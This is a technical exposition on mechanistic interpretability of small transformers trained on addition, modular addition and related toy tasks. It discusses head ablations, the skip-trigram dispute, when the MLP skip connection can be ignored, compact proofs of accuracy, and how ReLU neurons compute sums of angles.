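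Ablation supports part of the account of the heads. On questions with no carries, mean ablation of the head that handles the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The paper is inconsistent about which head this is. The main text identifies it as the third head, but an appendix table lists the large loss under "Head 1", which is the second head if one counts from zero. In both versions, a single head does the basic addition. This clear division between heads partly reflects the choice of model. Models with two or four heads also learned the task, but with two heads, each head attended to several digit pairs, and with four, two of the heads overlapped. Quirke and Barez chose three heads because the patterns were easiest to interpret.

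The one-layer model fails when a carry has to pass through several columns, as in 445 + 555. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the example of 555 + 446, which the model answers with 0901 instead of 1001. This error fits a simpler algorithm than the one in the table. The simpler algorithm adds each column and a carry from the column to its right, but doesn't check whether an incoming carry raises that right-hand column's sum from 9 to 10. The three-column algorithm would have gotten the hundreds digit right, so the two papers don't quite agree on what the one-layer model computes.

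Quirke and colleagues tried four and five heads in a single layer without lowering the loss, and the smallest model that did much better had two layers of three heads. The equations suggest that a second layer helps because, in a one-layer model, every head gets its keys and values from the original embeddings. No head can pass on a carry that the model worked out at an earlier position, so each position has to collect the raw digits again.

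Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, mostly with two or three layers. Twenty-nine got fewer than ten of a million test questions wrong, and 27 of those could do addition. An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27, but the heads that performed them varied, and in some models two heads shared one sub-task. In the four models they studied most closely, several heads delivered the carry to the MLP at the answer's position, and no single head was essential. The MLP then turned the carry into a digit. When the researchers gradually moved its carry input from one value to the other, the answer switched abruptly, as one would expect if the neurons apply a threshold.

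The redundancy makes head-by-head ablation less reliable, because it can miss the combined effect of a group of heads. In a model that also subtracts, replacing the outputs of one group of heads with their values from another question changed the answer digit every time, but replacing the output of any one of those heads had almost no effect.

### Models with no MLP and the skip-trigram dispute

Without an MLP, a head can affect the logits only by the direct route. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only model as a set of bigram and skip-trigram tables, which can be computed from the weights without running the model. A skip-trigram is a pattern "A … B C", where A occurs earlier, B is the current token and C comes next. Each head has two tables. The first, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives the attention score from every B to every A. The second, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect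 on the logit of every C when the head attends to A.

The second table doesn't involve B, which causes a characteristic error. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It does both by attending to "keep", which raises both words in either context, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes this error to heads handling tokens in pairs, and proposes a form of attention with terms for three tokens at once.

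An MLP can respond to combinations of an earlier token and the current one, because its neurons receive both the head's output and the current token's embedding. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examines this in models with a bilinear MLP, which multiplies pairs of linear functions of its input instead of applying ReLU. The MLP's output can therefore be split exactly into interactions between pairs of inputs, including pairs made up of the current token and an earlier token read through a head. The paper used this method to look for patterns that predict a quotation mark. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon.

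Buck Shlegeris objected to the claim about tables itself, which he took to mean that a one-layer model without an MLP is mathematically equivalent to a sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams. In his counterexample, there are four possible strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. If the string starts with A, the last letter is T when the second is C and F when the second is D. If it starts with B, these are swapped.

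No sum of skip-trigrams can do this, because each letter would add a fixed amount to the margin of T over F. The margins for AC and BD have to be positive and those for AD and BC negative. But both pairs contain A, B, C and D once each and Q twice, so the first two margins must have the same sum as the last two, which is impossible if the first two are positive and the last two are negative.

Two attention heads can choose between T and F based on both whether the string contains A or B and whether it contains C or D. The first head gives B a very high score, A a very low one, and C and D scores in between. If B is present, it takes nearly all the attention, and the head adds nothing to the logits. If A is present instead, the head attends to C or D, raising the logit of T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A and B exchanged and the answers reversed. This works because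 attention weights sum to 1, so a high score for one token reduces the attention to all the others. Whether the first head's "C … Q T" entry has any effect therefore depends on whether B is also in the string, which the entry doesn't show.

One of the framework's authors replied that the example was valuable. He said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that this could produce such behaviour. He denied claiming that skip-trigrams are independent. In the paper, "independent" referred to the heads, whose outputs are summed. He compared a skip-trigram to one protein's tendency to bind to another, which is real even though a third protein can block the binding.

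Shlegeris is right about the mathematics, a point largely conceded in the reply. The tables determine what the model does only in combination with the softmax, and one can't interpret their entries individually. The same is true of the modular-addition heads, whose products of waves exist only because more attention to a means less attention to b. It is less clear how much this matters in language models. Shlegeris mentioned an informal study in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model only moderately well.

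The two also disagreed about method. Shlegeris argued that understanding a model requires considering its inputs, because they determine which entries compete. The author agreed that input data is useful, for example to distinguish an intended skip-trigram from an error like "keep … in bay", but he worried more about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs. He had once studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs. He found interesting patterns, but on the full range of text the same components also did other things, often most of the time. Small models trained only on arithmetic largely avoid this problem.

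*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) builds on Shlegeris's argument with a trained model. The task is a symbolic version of the "Alice and Bob" sentences. Each input is a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and an end marker, and the model must predict the name that occurs only once. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The model has one layer, a width of 8, and no MLP or layer normalisation.

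A model with a single head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while one with two heads and the same number of parameters gets every input right. Adhikari compared each head's output at the end marker with the directions for the correct and the wrong name. The first head's output lies closest to the sum of the two directions, and the second's lies closest to the correct direction minus the wrong one. When the model adds the outputs, the wrong name roughly cancels. The second head's output also overlaps with the sum, so the heads don't divide the work perfectly.

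Skip-gram models can solve the task if their tables can use positions, though Adhikari describes it as beyond their capacity. Such a table would add 1 for each name in the first two places and subtract 1 for the name in the third, which leaves the unrepeated name at 1 and all others at 0. The trained heads look similar. One attends to the first two names, while the other attends mostly to the third place and partly subtracts the name there. When Adhikari trained the same model without position vectors, its accuracy fell to about 70%.

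He also reports that the subtracting head shifts its attention towards whichever of the first two names is not repeated. This shift can only be an average over different names, because in a one-layer model the attention scores of the first two names don't depend on the third. The ratio between the weights on the first "John" and the first "Mary" must therefore be the same for "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary". The perfect score also covers only inputs the model was trained on, because every training batch contained all 60 inputs and none were left for a test.

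## When the skip connection around the MLP can be ignored

Analyses of modular addition often leave out the MLP skip and treat the logits as a sum over neurons alone. In the notation used so far, they drop two of the terms below and keep the rest:

```
logits = W_U x0(2) + Σ_h W_U r_h      (the MLP skip: dropped)
         + W_L N + W_U b_out          (the MLP's output: kept)

N      = ReLU(W_in x1 + b_in)         (x1 stays as it was)
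```

Dropping the skip removes the direct path and every head's direct effect on the logits. The neurons still receive the full x1, so the heads keep all their influence through the neurons. W_in and W_U can respond to different directions in the residual stream, so a model can depend completely on its heads even if it hardly depends on its MLP skip. If the skip is negligible, explaining the logits only requires explaining the activations N and the neuron-logit map W_L.

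### What the ablations found

Nanda and colleagues replaced the MLP skip with zero and with its average over inputs. They also replaced the heads' outputs and the attention skip with zero.

| Component removed | Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP skip | average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP skip | zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention skip | zero | 19.1 |
| All heads | zero | 24.3 |

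Neither ablation of the skip connection around the MLP changed the accuracy. Removing the attention heads or the skip connection around them raised the loss far above that of uniform guessing, which is about 4.73.

Without the heads, no information about a and b reaches the "=" position, so the model produces the same logits on every input. Each answer is correct equally often, so the lowest loss possible with fixed logits is 4.73. The actual loss of 24.3 implies that the highest logit is at least 19.6 above the average. The model would give the same answer every time, probably with high confidence, and be right on one input in 113.

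The attention skip is more surprising, because at "=" it carries the same vector on every input. Mean ablation would replace that vector with itself and leave the loss unchanged at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss of 19.1 therefore shows that the later weights depend on that constant vector, as in Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100.

Nanda and colleagues don't explain why this constant matters so much. Judging from the equations, the reason may be that the fixed offset the "=" vector adds to each pre-activation is part of the neuron's threshold. Suppose the heads add between −3 and 3 to a neuron's pre-activation and the offset is 1. The neuron is active whenever the heads add more than −1. Without the offset, it is active only when they add more than 0, and its activation is lower by up to 1 on every input where it used to be active. The same thing happens to all 512 neurons at once, with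 different offsets. Training could have stored these offsets in the bias b_in instead, and removing the attention skip would then have done no harm through the neurons.

The "=" vector also directly affects the logits, but this probably explains little of the damage, because zero-ablating the MLP skip connection removes that effect too and barely raised the loss. The direct effect could be large only if the heads' direct effects happened to cancel it.

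### How small the effect is

Removing the skip connection around the MLP has a large effect relative to the original loss but a tiny one in absolute terms. Zero ablation makes the loss 3.8 times as high, which Nanda and colleagues call a significant increase, but they ignore the skip connection because the loss is so low to begin with. The loss rises by 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, about one seven-millionth of the loss from uniform guessing. Accuracy doesn't change, but it stays the same until the model ranks a wrong answer above the correct one.

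Margins are more informative. If m_c is the correct answer's margin over wrong answer c, the loss on one input is:

```
loss = ln( 1 + Σ_c exp(−m_c) ) ≈ Σ_c exp(−m_c)     (when the loss is small)
```

Lowering every margin by δ multiplies a small loss by exp(δ). The 3.8-fold increase in loss without the skip therefore corresponds to a drop of ln 3.8, or about 1.3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), in every margin. This is roughly 9% of the negative logarithm of the original loss, −ln(2.4 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 15.2 nats. For mean ablation the drop is 1.1 nats, which suggests that most of the skip's small contribution varies with the input. By this measure the skip has a modest but real effect, and the model works without it because its margins are much larger than necessary.

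The estimate of 1.3 nats assumes that all inputs lose about the same amount. We can't check this from the average loss, because a few bad inputs can dominate it. For example, the average loss would also rise to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ if 99% of inputs stayed at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the other 1% lost 5.6 nats each.

For a model this small and accurate, however, the average loss also limits the loss on the worst input. There are at most 12,769 inputs, so their losses after zero ablation add up to at most 0.012, and no single input can have a higher loss than that. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct answer then has a probability of at most one half. The average loss therefore rules out any errors, and it implies that the correct answer's logit is still at least 4.4 higher than any other on every input. This argument fails for less accurate models. An average loss of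 0.001 would give a total of 12.8, which allows up to 18 errors.

### A worst-case test

A more general test compares the skip's effect with the margin on each input separately. Let m be the correct answer's margin over a wrong answer c on the input (a, b), and let s be the part of that margin that comes from the skip. Without layer normalisation, removing the skip changes the margin from m to m − s and has no other effect. For a model that gets every input right:

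```
no prediction changes if  s(a, b, c) < m(a, b, c)
for every input (a, b) and every wrong answer c
```

A negative s is harmless because the skip connection then raises the wrong answer's logit relative to the correct one's, so removing it increases the margin. For mean ablation, s is the skip's deviation from its average. The modular-addition model has about 1.4 million margins (12,769 × 112), and a computer can check them all in moments.

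A simpler and stricter version of the test needs only one number from the skip for each input, the gap between the highest and lowest logits it produces. If this gap is smaller than the correct answer's lead over the runner-up, removing the skip can't change the prediction, because it can't change any margin by more than the gap. Some predictions will fail this test even though removing the skip wouldn't change them, because the skip's highest logit may belong to an answer whose total logit is far below the correct answer's.

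### Bounding a path without running every input

Checking every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how to bound a path's effect from the weights in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one head, a width of 32 and no MLP, so its only skip is the direct path from the last number to the logits. On average, the models get 99.92% of all inputs right.

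The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. When it attends to a number, it raises that number's logit above the others by about 21.7 on average. Entries in the direct path's table have a typical size of about 2.5, and Gross and colleagues judged the path's contribution negligible.

They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the model's true accuracy is at least that number. Where the program doesn't calculate a component exactly, it uses the worst possible value for the model's accuracy. They call this pessimal ablation. In the shorter proofs, for each possible last number, the program finds the gap between the highest and lowest logits from the direct path. It then assigns the lowest logit to the correct answer and the highest to a wrong one. If the head's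 margin, also estimated pessimistically, is larger than the gap, the program counts the model as correct on that input.

The table below shows the guaranteed accuracy for several kinds of proof, averaged over the 151 models. Every proof except the exhaustive check also relies on pessimistic assumptions about other parts of the model, so the direct path doesn't account for the whole shortfall.

| Type of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
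|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Calculate each path exactly, check a reduced set of sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Treat the paths separately, with averages split off | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without splitting off averages | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Approximate the direct path, bound the error by differences between logits | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| The same, but bound the error by singular values | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

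The rows differ only in the bounding method; the models and the small effect of their direct path are the same throughout. A crude method can make a negligible path look capable of making nearly every prediction wrong, so a failed bound is only weak evidence that the path matters. A successful bound proves that the path can't change the predictions it covers.

Splitting terms into an average over one input and a deviation from that average doubled the guarantee from 35% to 70%. The program can combine the average exactly with the other terms, so it needs a worst-case bound only for the deviation. This suits the direct path well because its logits are nearly the same whatever the last number is. The reasoning is similar to that behind mean ablation.

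Another technique bounds the gap between logits without computing the logits. Applied to the vector x1 that the MLP skip carries, it gives:

```
max over c, c' of [ (W_U x1)_c − (W_U x1)_c' ]
    ≤  Σ_k |x1_k| · max over c, c' of [ W_U[c, k] − W_U[c', k] ]
```

Each coordinate k of the stream adds to the bound its absolute value times the largest difference between two entries in its column of W_U. The bound is never too small, but it can be too large because it does not account for cancellation between coordinates. If x1 is (1, −1) and both columns of W_U are (2, 0), the two logits are both 0 and the true gap is 0, but the bound is 4. Gross and colleagues found that such errors grow quickly when a proof multiplies several approximated matrices. For one part of the attention calculation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

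The longer proofs also work on larger problems. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but a proof of the second type in the table guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a model, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof. Such a proof would support the claim that a skip connection is negligible with a guarantee about every possible input, instead of an average over a sample.

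Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, extended the approach to a modular-addition model with an MLP. They note that the skip connection around the MLP contributes little, and they leave it out of their formula for the logits. The skip can't contribute much because the attention weights in their model are fixed at one half for each number.

### Why the skip can't help on average when attention is constant

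With constant attention, every head adds half of what it would add for a and half of what it would add for b. The skip's contribution to the logit of answer c is therefore a sum of separate terms for the two numbers, plus a constant:

```
skip_c(a, b) = f_c(a) + f_c(b) + k_c

where f_c(a) = ½ Σ_h (W_U W_O W_V W_E)[c, a]
```

The constant k_c contains the contributions of the "=" token and the position vectors. No term depends on a and b jointly, although the correct answer does.

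Consider the score that the skip gives to the answer a + b + s, where s is a fixed shift and all sums are modulo p. The correct answer has s = 0, and every other s gives a wrong answer. Now add up these scores over all p² pairs. For a fixed a, the answer a + b + s takes each of the p possible values exactly once as b runs through all the numbers, so:

```
Σ_a Σ_b f_{a+b+s}(a) = Σ_a Σ_c f_c(a)
```

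The right-hand side doesn't depend on s. The sum of the f_c(b) terms doesn't either, by the same argument with a and b exchanged, and neither does the sum of the k_c terms, because every answer is correct for the same number of pairs. The skip's total score over all pairs is therefore the same for the correct answer as for the answer that is off by any given shift, so its average contribution to the margin between them is exactly zero, whatever the weights are.

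For example, suppose the skip adds 1 to the logit of 2a and 1 to the logit of 2b. When a = b, as in 5 + 5, the correct answer's logit rises by 2. On every other input, the correct answer gains nothing and two wrong answers gain 1 each. With 113 numbers, the correct answer gains a total of 226 over all 12,769 pairs. The wrong answer a + b + 1 also gains 226, because 2a equals a + b + 1 on 113 pairs and 2b does on another 113.

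The same argument applies to part of the neurons' output. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. With constant attention, each pre-activation is the sum of a term for a, a term for b and a constant, so the x/2 half contributes to the logits in the same additive form as the skip connection. It therefore can't favour the correct answer on average either, and any average margin must come from the |x|/2 half.

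An average of zero doesn't make the skip useless, because it could help on the inputs that need help and hurt where the margin is large. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a contribution of this kind in a constant-attention model that adds modulo 59. The model places the numbers on circles and uses the average of the two points to find the answer. This works badly when the two points are on opposite sides of a circle, since their average is then close to the centre whatever the sum is. The embedding also contains extra circles that compensate. Their formula for the extra score is linear in the embeddings, and for the correct answer it comes to:

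```
−½ [ cos(w(a − b)) + cos(w(b − a)) ] = −cos(w(a − b))
```

The score is close to 1 for the opposite pairs that cause trouble and −1 when a equals b, and it averages to zero over all pairs. The three main circles alone get 99.7% of inputs right, the three extra circles alone get 16.7%, and all six together get 100%. The extra score has the additive form, so either the skip connection or the x/2 half of the neurons could carry it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the extra circles don't play a significant role in the final predictions, but an explanation of the last 0.3% would have to include them.

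The zero average also requires averaging over all pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, and a constant-attention model trained the same way could use the skip to raise its margins on those pairs. The average over all pairs would still be zero, so for each shift s, an average gain of 7 logits on the training pairs would mean an average loss of 3 logits on the test pairs. In such a model, a skip that helps on the training data is a sign of memorisation.

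### What changes when attention depends on the input

The model of Nanda and colleagues has variable attention weights, so the zero-average argument doesn't apply to it. The products that its heads compute can favour the correct answer on average. Suppose a head gives a the weight ½ − α[cos(wa) − cos(wb)], gives b the rest, and adds cos(w(a − c)) to the logit of c when it attends to a. Multiplying out the head's output gives several terms, including:

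```
α cos(w(a + b − c))
```

This term is largest when c is the correct answer. The other terms cancel when averaged over all pairs, so on average the head adds α[1 − cos(ws)] to the correct answer's margin over the answer that is off by s. This amount is positive for every wrong answer. A head like this could do part of the addition and pass the result through the skip connection without using any MLP neurons.

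In the trained model, only heads 0 and 2 supply such products, since those from heads 1 and 3 cancel. The loss of about 1.1 nats under mean ablation might come from heads 0 and 2, but as far as I know, nobody has tested this by ablating their direct effects separately. The skip's small contribution was measured in this model, and a different training run could in principle give a different result.

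### A procedure for testing the skip

An analyst who wants to drop the MLP skip from a new model can test it in four steps:

1. Run the model on every input, or on a large sample, and store the skip's logits W_U x1 separately from the MLP's. The two should add up to the model's real logits.
2. Replace W_U x1 with zero, with its average, and with its value on another random input. Leave the x1 that enters the neurons alone, because changing it would also remove the heads' effect through the neurons.
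3. Compare s with m for every input and wrong answer. Report the smallest remaining margin and the number of changed predictions along with the loss.
4. Repeat the test on models trained from other random starting points and on checkpoints saved during training.

The three ablations in step 2 test different things. If zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, the skip connection mainly supplies a constant, which the analyst can keep as a fixed bias while dropping the rest of the skip's output. If mean ablation also does damage, the skip's variation across inputs matters. Resample ablation usually does more damage than mean ablation even when that variation is pure noise, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

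Step 4 matters because the published figures for the skip describe one trained network. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design. All four used the same general algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed from run to run. The relative contributions of the skip and the neurons could also differ.

Checkpoints from training can show whether the skip was ever important. In the main model, memorisation lasted until about pass 1,400, the general algorithm formed from then until pass 9,400, and the memorised solution faded by about pass 14,000. Testing the skip at one checkpoint from each period, on training and test pairs separately, would show whether it helped to memorise the training pairs.

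The result also has to be established again for each task. The two-digit subtraction analysis described later describes the direct terms as negligible too, but that finding is about a different model.

### Where the skip has to stay

In a language model, dropping the skip connection removes the direct path's table of next-token scores and everything the heads add directly to the logits. In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, this would leave only the MLP's logits, and Turner and colleagues' model would predict "ATION" instead of "E".

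The skip can also be useful when some answers are more common than others. The largest of four random numbers from 0 to 63 is 63 on about 6% of inputs and 0 on only one input in 16.8 million. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the direct path slightly favours larger numbers, which matches these frequencies. The skip has no such use in modular addition, because each of the 113 answers is correct for 113 input pairs.

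Whether the skip connection can be ignored also depends on the token at the position that produces the answer. In modular addition that token is always "=", but in the five-digit addition model of Quirke and Barez, the position that predicts the second answer digit holds the first answer digit. The direct path there varies with the input and could carry useful information, so each answer position needs its own test.

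With layer normalisation before the unembedding, removing the skip changes the divisor as well as the sum, so the margin after removal is no longer m − s. A positive divisor can't change which answer has the highest logit, so the worst-case test for predictions still works if s and m use the same recorded divisor. The loss depends on the new divisor, so an analyst has to recalculate the divisor before measuring how much the removal increases the loss.

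## What the MLP neurons compute in modular addition

Without the MLP skip, the modular-addition model's logits are the neuron-logit map W_L times the activations N, plus a constant. To explain the model's answers, we therefore need to explain what W_L contains and how N depends on a and b. Nanda and colleagues explained W_L in detail. They also gave formulas that fit N well, but did not explain how ReLU produces activations of that form, and later researchers have disagreed about what the neurons do.

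### Adding numbers as angles

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The model represents a number a as the angle wa, in the form of the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Since 113 steps of size w make a whole number of turns, a sum that goes past 113 ends up at the same angle as its remainder. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the model uses this in four steps:

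```
1. embed     a → cos(wa), sin(wa)        b → cos(wb), sin(wb)
2. combine   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
             sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. compare   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. add up    logit of c = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))
```

The second step is the hard one because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. The third step also involves products, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each possible answer c, so the matrix W_L can compute it.

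For the input "5 7 =" and frequency 14, each unit corresponds to 44.6°. The 5 is at 223.0° and the 7 at 312.2°, which add up to 535.2°, or 175.2° after a full turn. The answer 12 is at the same angle, so its score is cos(0°) = 1. The answer 13 is 44.6° away and scores 0.71. The answer 20 is off by 8 but scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of 113, a full turn, which puts it only 3.2° away.

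One frequency therefore identifies the right answer only by a tiny margin. A second frequency can rule out the answers that the first one can't. At frequency 35, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990, so the sum of the two waves is about 2 for the right answer and about 0 for that wrong one. An answer that is off by 16 still does well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but at frequency 52 it scores −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56 for this value, apparently with two digits swapped.)

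If each of the five key frequencies had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6. To beat every wrong answer by at least 20, the model would need a weight of about 8 on each frequency. With frequency 14 alone, it would need a weight of about 13,000.

### What the neuron-logit map contains

One can write any list of 113 numbers, such as a column of W_L, as a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves, so the map could in principle contain all 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that it contains almost nothing except the five key ones:

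```
W_L ≈ Σ_k [ cos(w_k c) u_kᵀ + sin(w_k c) v_kᵀ ]      k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
```

Here cos(w_k c) is a column of 113 numbers, one for each c, and u_k and v_k each list 512 weights, one per neuron. The part of W_L that this formula leaves out has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) less than 0.55% of W_L's. W_L is very close to a matrix of rank 10, though a matrix of its size could have a rank of up to 113. The logits therefore depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the activations, u_k · N and v_k · N for each of the five frequencies.

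If the algorithm is right, those ten sums should be multiples of cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). Nanda and colleagues calculated them for every input and fitted one wave to each:

| Frequency | Fit to u_k · N | Variance explained | Fit to v_k · N | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.1 cos(w(a+b)) | 93.2% | 44.1 sin(w(a+b)) | 93.5% |
| 35 | 42.2 cos(w(a+b)) | 96.8% | 41.8 sin(w(a+b)) | 96.5% |
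| 41 | 44.8 cos(w(a+b)) | 97.0% | 44.5 sin(w(a+b)) | 97.0% |
| 42 | 66.6 cos(w(a+b)) | 96.4% | 67.8 sin(w(a+b)) | 96.4% |
| 52 | 63.0 cos(w(a+b)) | 97.4% | 64.5 sin(w(a+b)) | 98.2% |

The fitted coefficients also agree with the algorithm. A sum of the form p cos(wa)cos(wb) − q sin(wa)sin(wb) depends only on a + b if p and q are equal. Otherwise it also contains the wave ½(p − q) cos(w(a−b)), which carries no information about the answer. At frequency 14, p is 44.6 and q is 43.6, so this unwanted wave has amplitude 0.5, compared to 44.1 for the useful cos(w(a+b)) wave. The largest mismatch is at frequency 52, where the amplitudes are 2.5 and 63.0.

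Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations or the logits and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the best-fitting sum of five waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

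Removing the ten directions makes the model worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 4.73. Keeping only those directions halves the loss. These two results mostly confirm that W_L has low rank. W_L hardly responds to the other 502 directions, so discarding them was unlikely to raise the loss much, whatever the neurons compute. The table of fitted waves is better evidence that the neurons add angles.

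The sum of five waves explains 95% of the variance in the logits and gives a lower loss than the real logits do. The remaining 5% therefore raises the loss on average, but the model still computes it. The lower loss is evidence that the five waves are sufficient for the task, but not that they describe the model completely, because an exact description would reproduce the model's loss.

The four networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from other random starting points gave similar results. Single waves explained 92.7% to 99.3% of the variance in the weighted sums. Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the losses to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered them from just over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

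### Neurons grouped by frequency

The individual neurons in this model are also simple, though a weighted sum of all 512 could be a clean wave even if no single neuron were. For most neurons, a formula with waves at one key frequency fits the activation well, so Nanda and colleagues sorted those neurons into five clusters by frequency. The cluster for frequency 14 has 44 neurons.

The columns of W_L are divided the same way. The 44 columns for the frequency-14 cluster contain only the cosine and sine waves of frequency 14, with negligible remainders. Each column therefore has the form r cos(wc + ψ), so two numbers, a size r and an output phase ψ, describe all 113 of its entries. The MLP does five nearly separate calculations, and their results combine only in the logits.

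This separation probably helps the model. If a neuron received waves at two frequencies, ReLU would mix them and produce terms such as cos(w₁a)cos(w₂b), which none of the four steps uses. Keeping the frequencies in different neurons avoids most of these terms.

### How ReLU adds two angles

The second step of the algorithm requires products of waves, but ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, and the clusters don't explain how a neuron multiplies. Yip and colleagues pointed out that previous work had described the MLP's inputs and outputs without explaining how it turns one into the other. They worked this out for models with constant attention, which add modulo 59 and have 512 neurons. The attention heads in these models don't compute any of the products, so ReLU has to produce them all.

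Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's pre-activation is mostly a wave of one frequency in a plus the same wave in b. Up to a scale factor, it is:

```
½ [cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)
```

Here w is 2πk/59, and the input phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. The right-hand side follows from the standard formula for adding two cosines. Its first factor is the same for every neuron in the cluster. The second factor contains a + b, but at half the required angle, so the MLP has to double it.

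The neurons do this jointly, thanks to a pattern in their weights. In each neuron's column of W_L, the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. For frequency 12 in the main model, a straight line with this slope fits the phases with an R² above 0.99. Write A for the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) and s for the angle w(a+b)/2. The cluster's contribution to the logit of c is then:

```
|A| · Σ_i r_i · ReLU[ ±cos(s + φ_i) ] · cos(wc + 2φ_i)
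```

The sign is that of A. If a cluster has many neurons, with phases spread around the whole circle, this sum is close to an integral over all phases. To evaluate it for the plus sign, substitute x = s + φ and write δ for w(a+b−c):

```
∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ            over a full circle
  = ∫ ReLU[cos x] cos(2x − δ) dx               because wc − 2s = −δ
  = cos δ · ∫ ReLU[cos x] cos 2x dx            (1)
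  + sin δ · ∫ ReLU[cos x] sin 2x dx            (2)
```

Integral (2) is zero, because ReLU[cos x] is the same for x and −x while sin 2x changes sign. In integral (1), ReLU leaves only the range where cos x is positive, from −π/2 to π/2:

```
∫ cos x cos 2x dx = ½ ∫ (cos x + cos 3x) dx = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3
```

The result is ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), the score that the third step of the algorithm requires. The constant matches the one Yip and colleagues give. A minus sign inside the ReLU doesn't change the result, because it shifts every input phase by half a turn, which shifts the doubled output phase by a full turn.

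The sum over neurons approximates this integral numerically. Each neuron represents a rectangle whose height is the integrand at the neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. For example, suppose a cluster had seven neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases, and a, b and c were all 0. Three neurons would be active, with activations of 1, 0.62 and 0.62. Their output weights for the correct answer would be 1, −0.22 and −0.22. The products add up to 0.723, and multiplying by the rectangles' width of 2π/7 gives 0.649, compared to the exact value of 0.667. For any other input and answer, the error of these seven neurons would be at most about 5% of the integral's peak value.

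The trained clusters are larger and less regular. In the main model's cluster for frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049, close to the mean, as it would be if the phases were drawn independently at random. The neurons cover the circle but are not evenly spaced, although Yip and colleagues call their phases roughly uniform.

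### How accurate the integral is

Yip and colleagues first measured the error by running every input, then derived an upper limit on it from the weights alone. The slope of the integrand is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2d. They added up these worst cases and included an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. The resulting limit holds for every input and takes one pass over the neurons to calculate.

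| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors are fractions of the integral's average size, so a limit of 1 or more would be worthless. These limits are well below 1, but roughly 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. They are this loose because they cover the worst case, in which all the rectangles err in the same direction. In the model, a region with too many neurons often lies next to one with too few, so some of the errors cancel. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to account for this cancellation efficiently.

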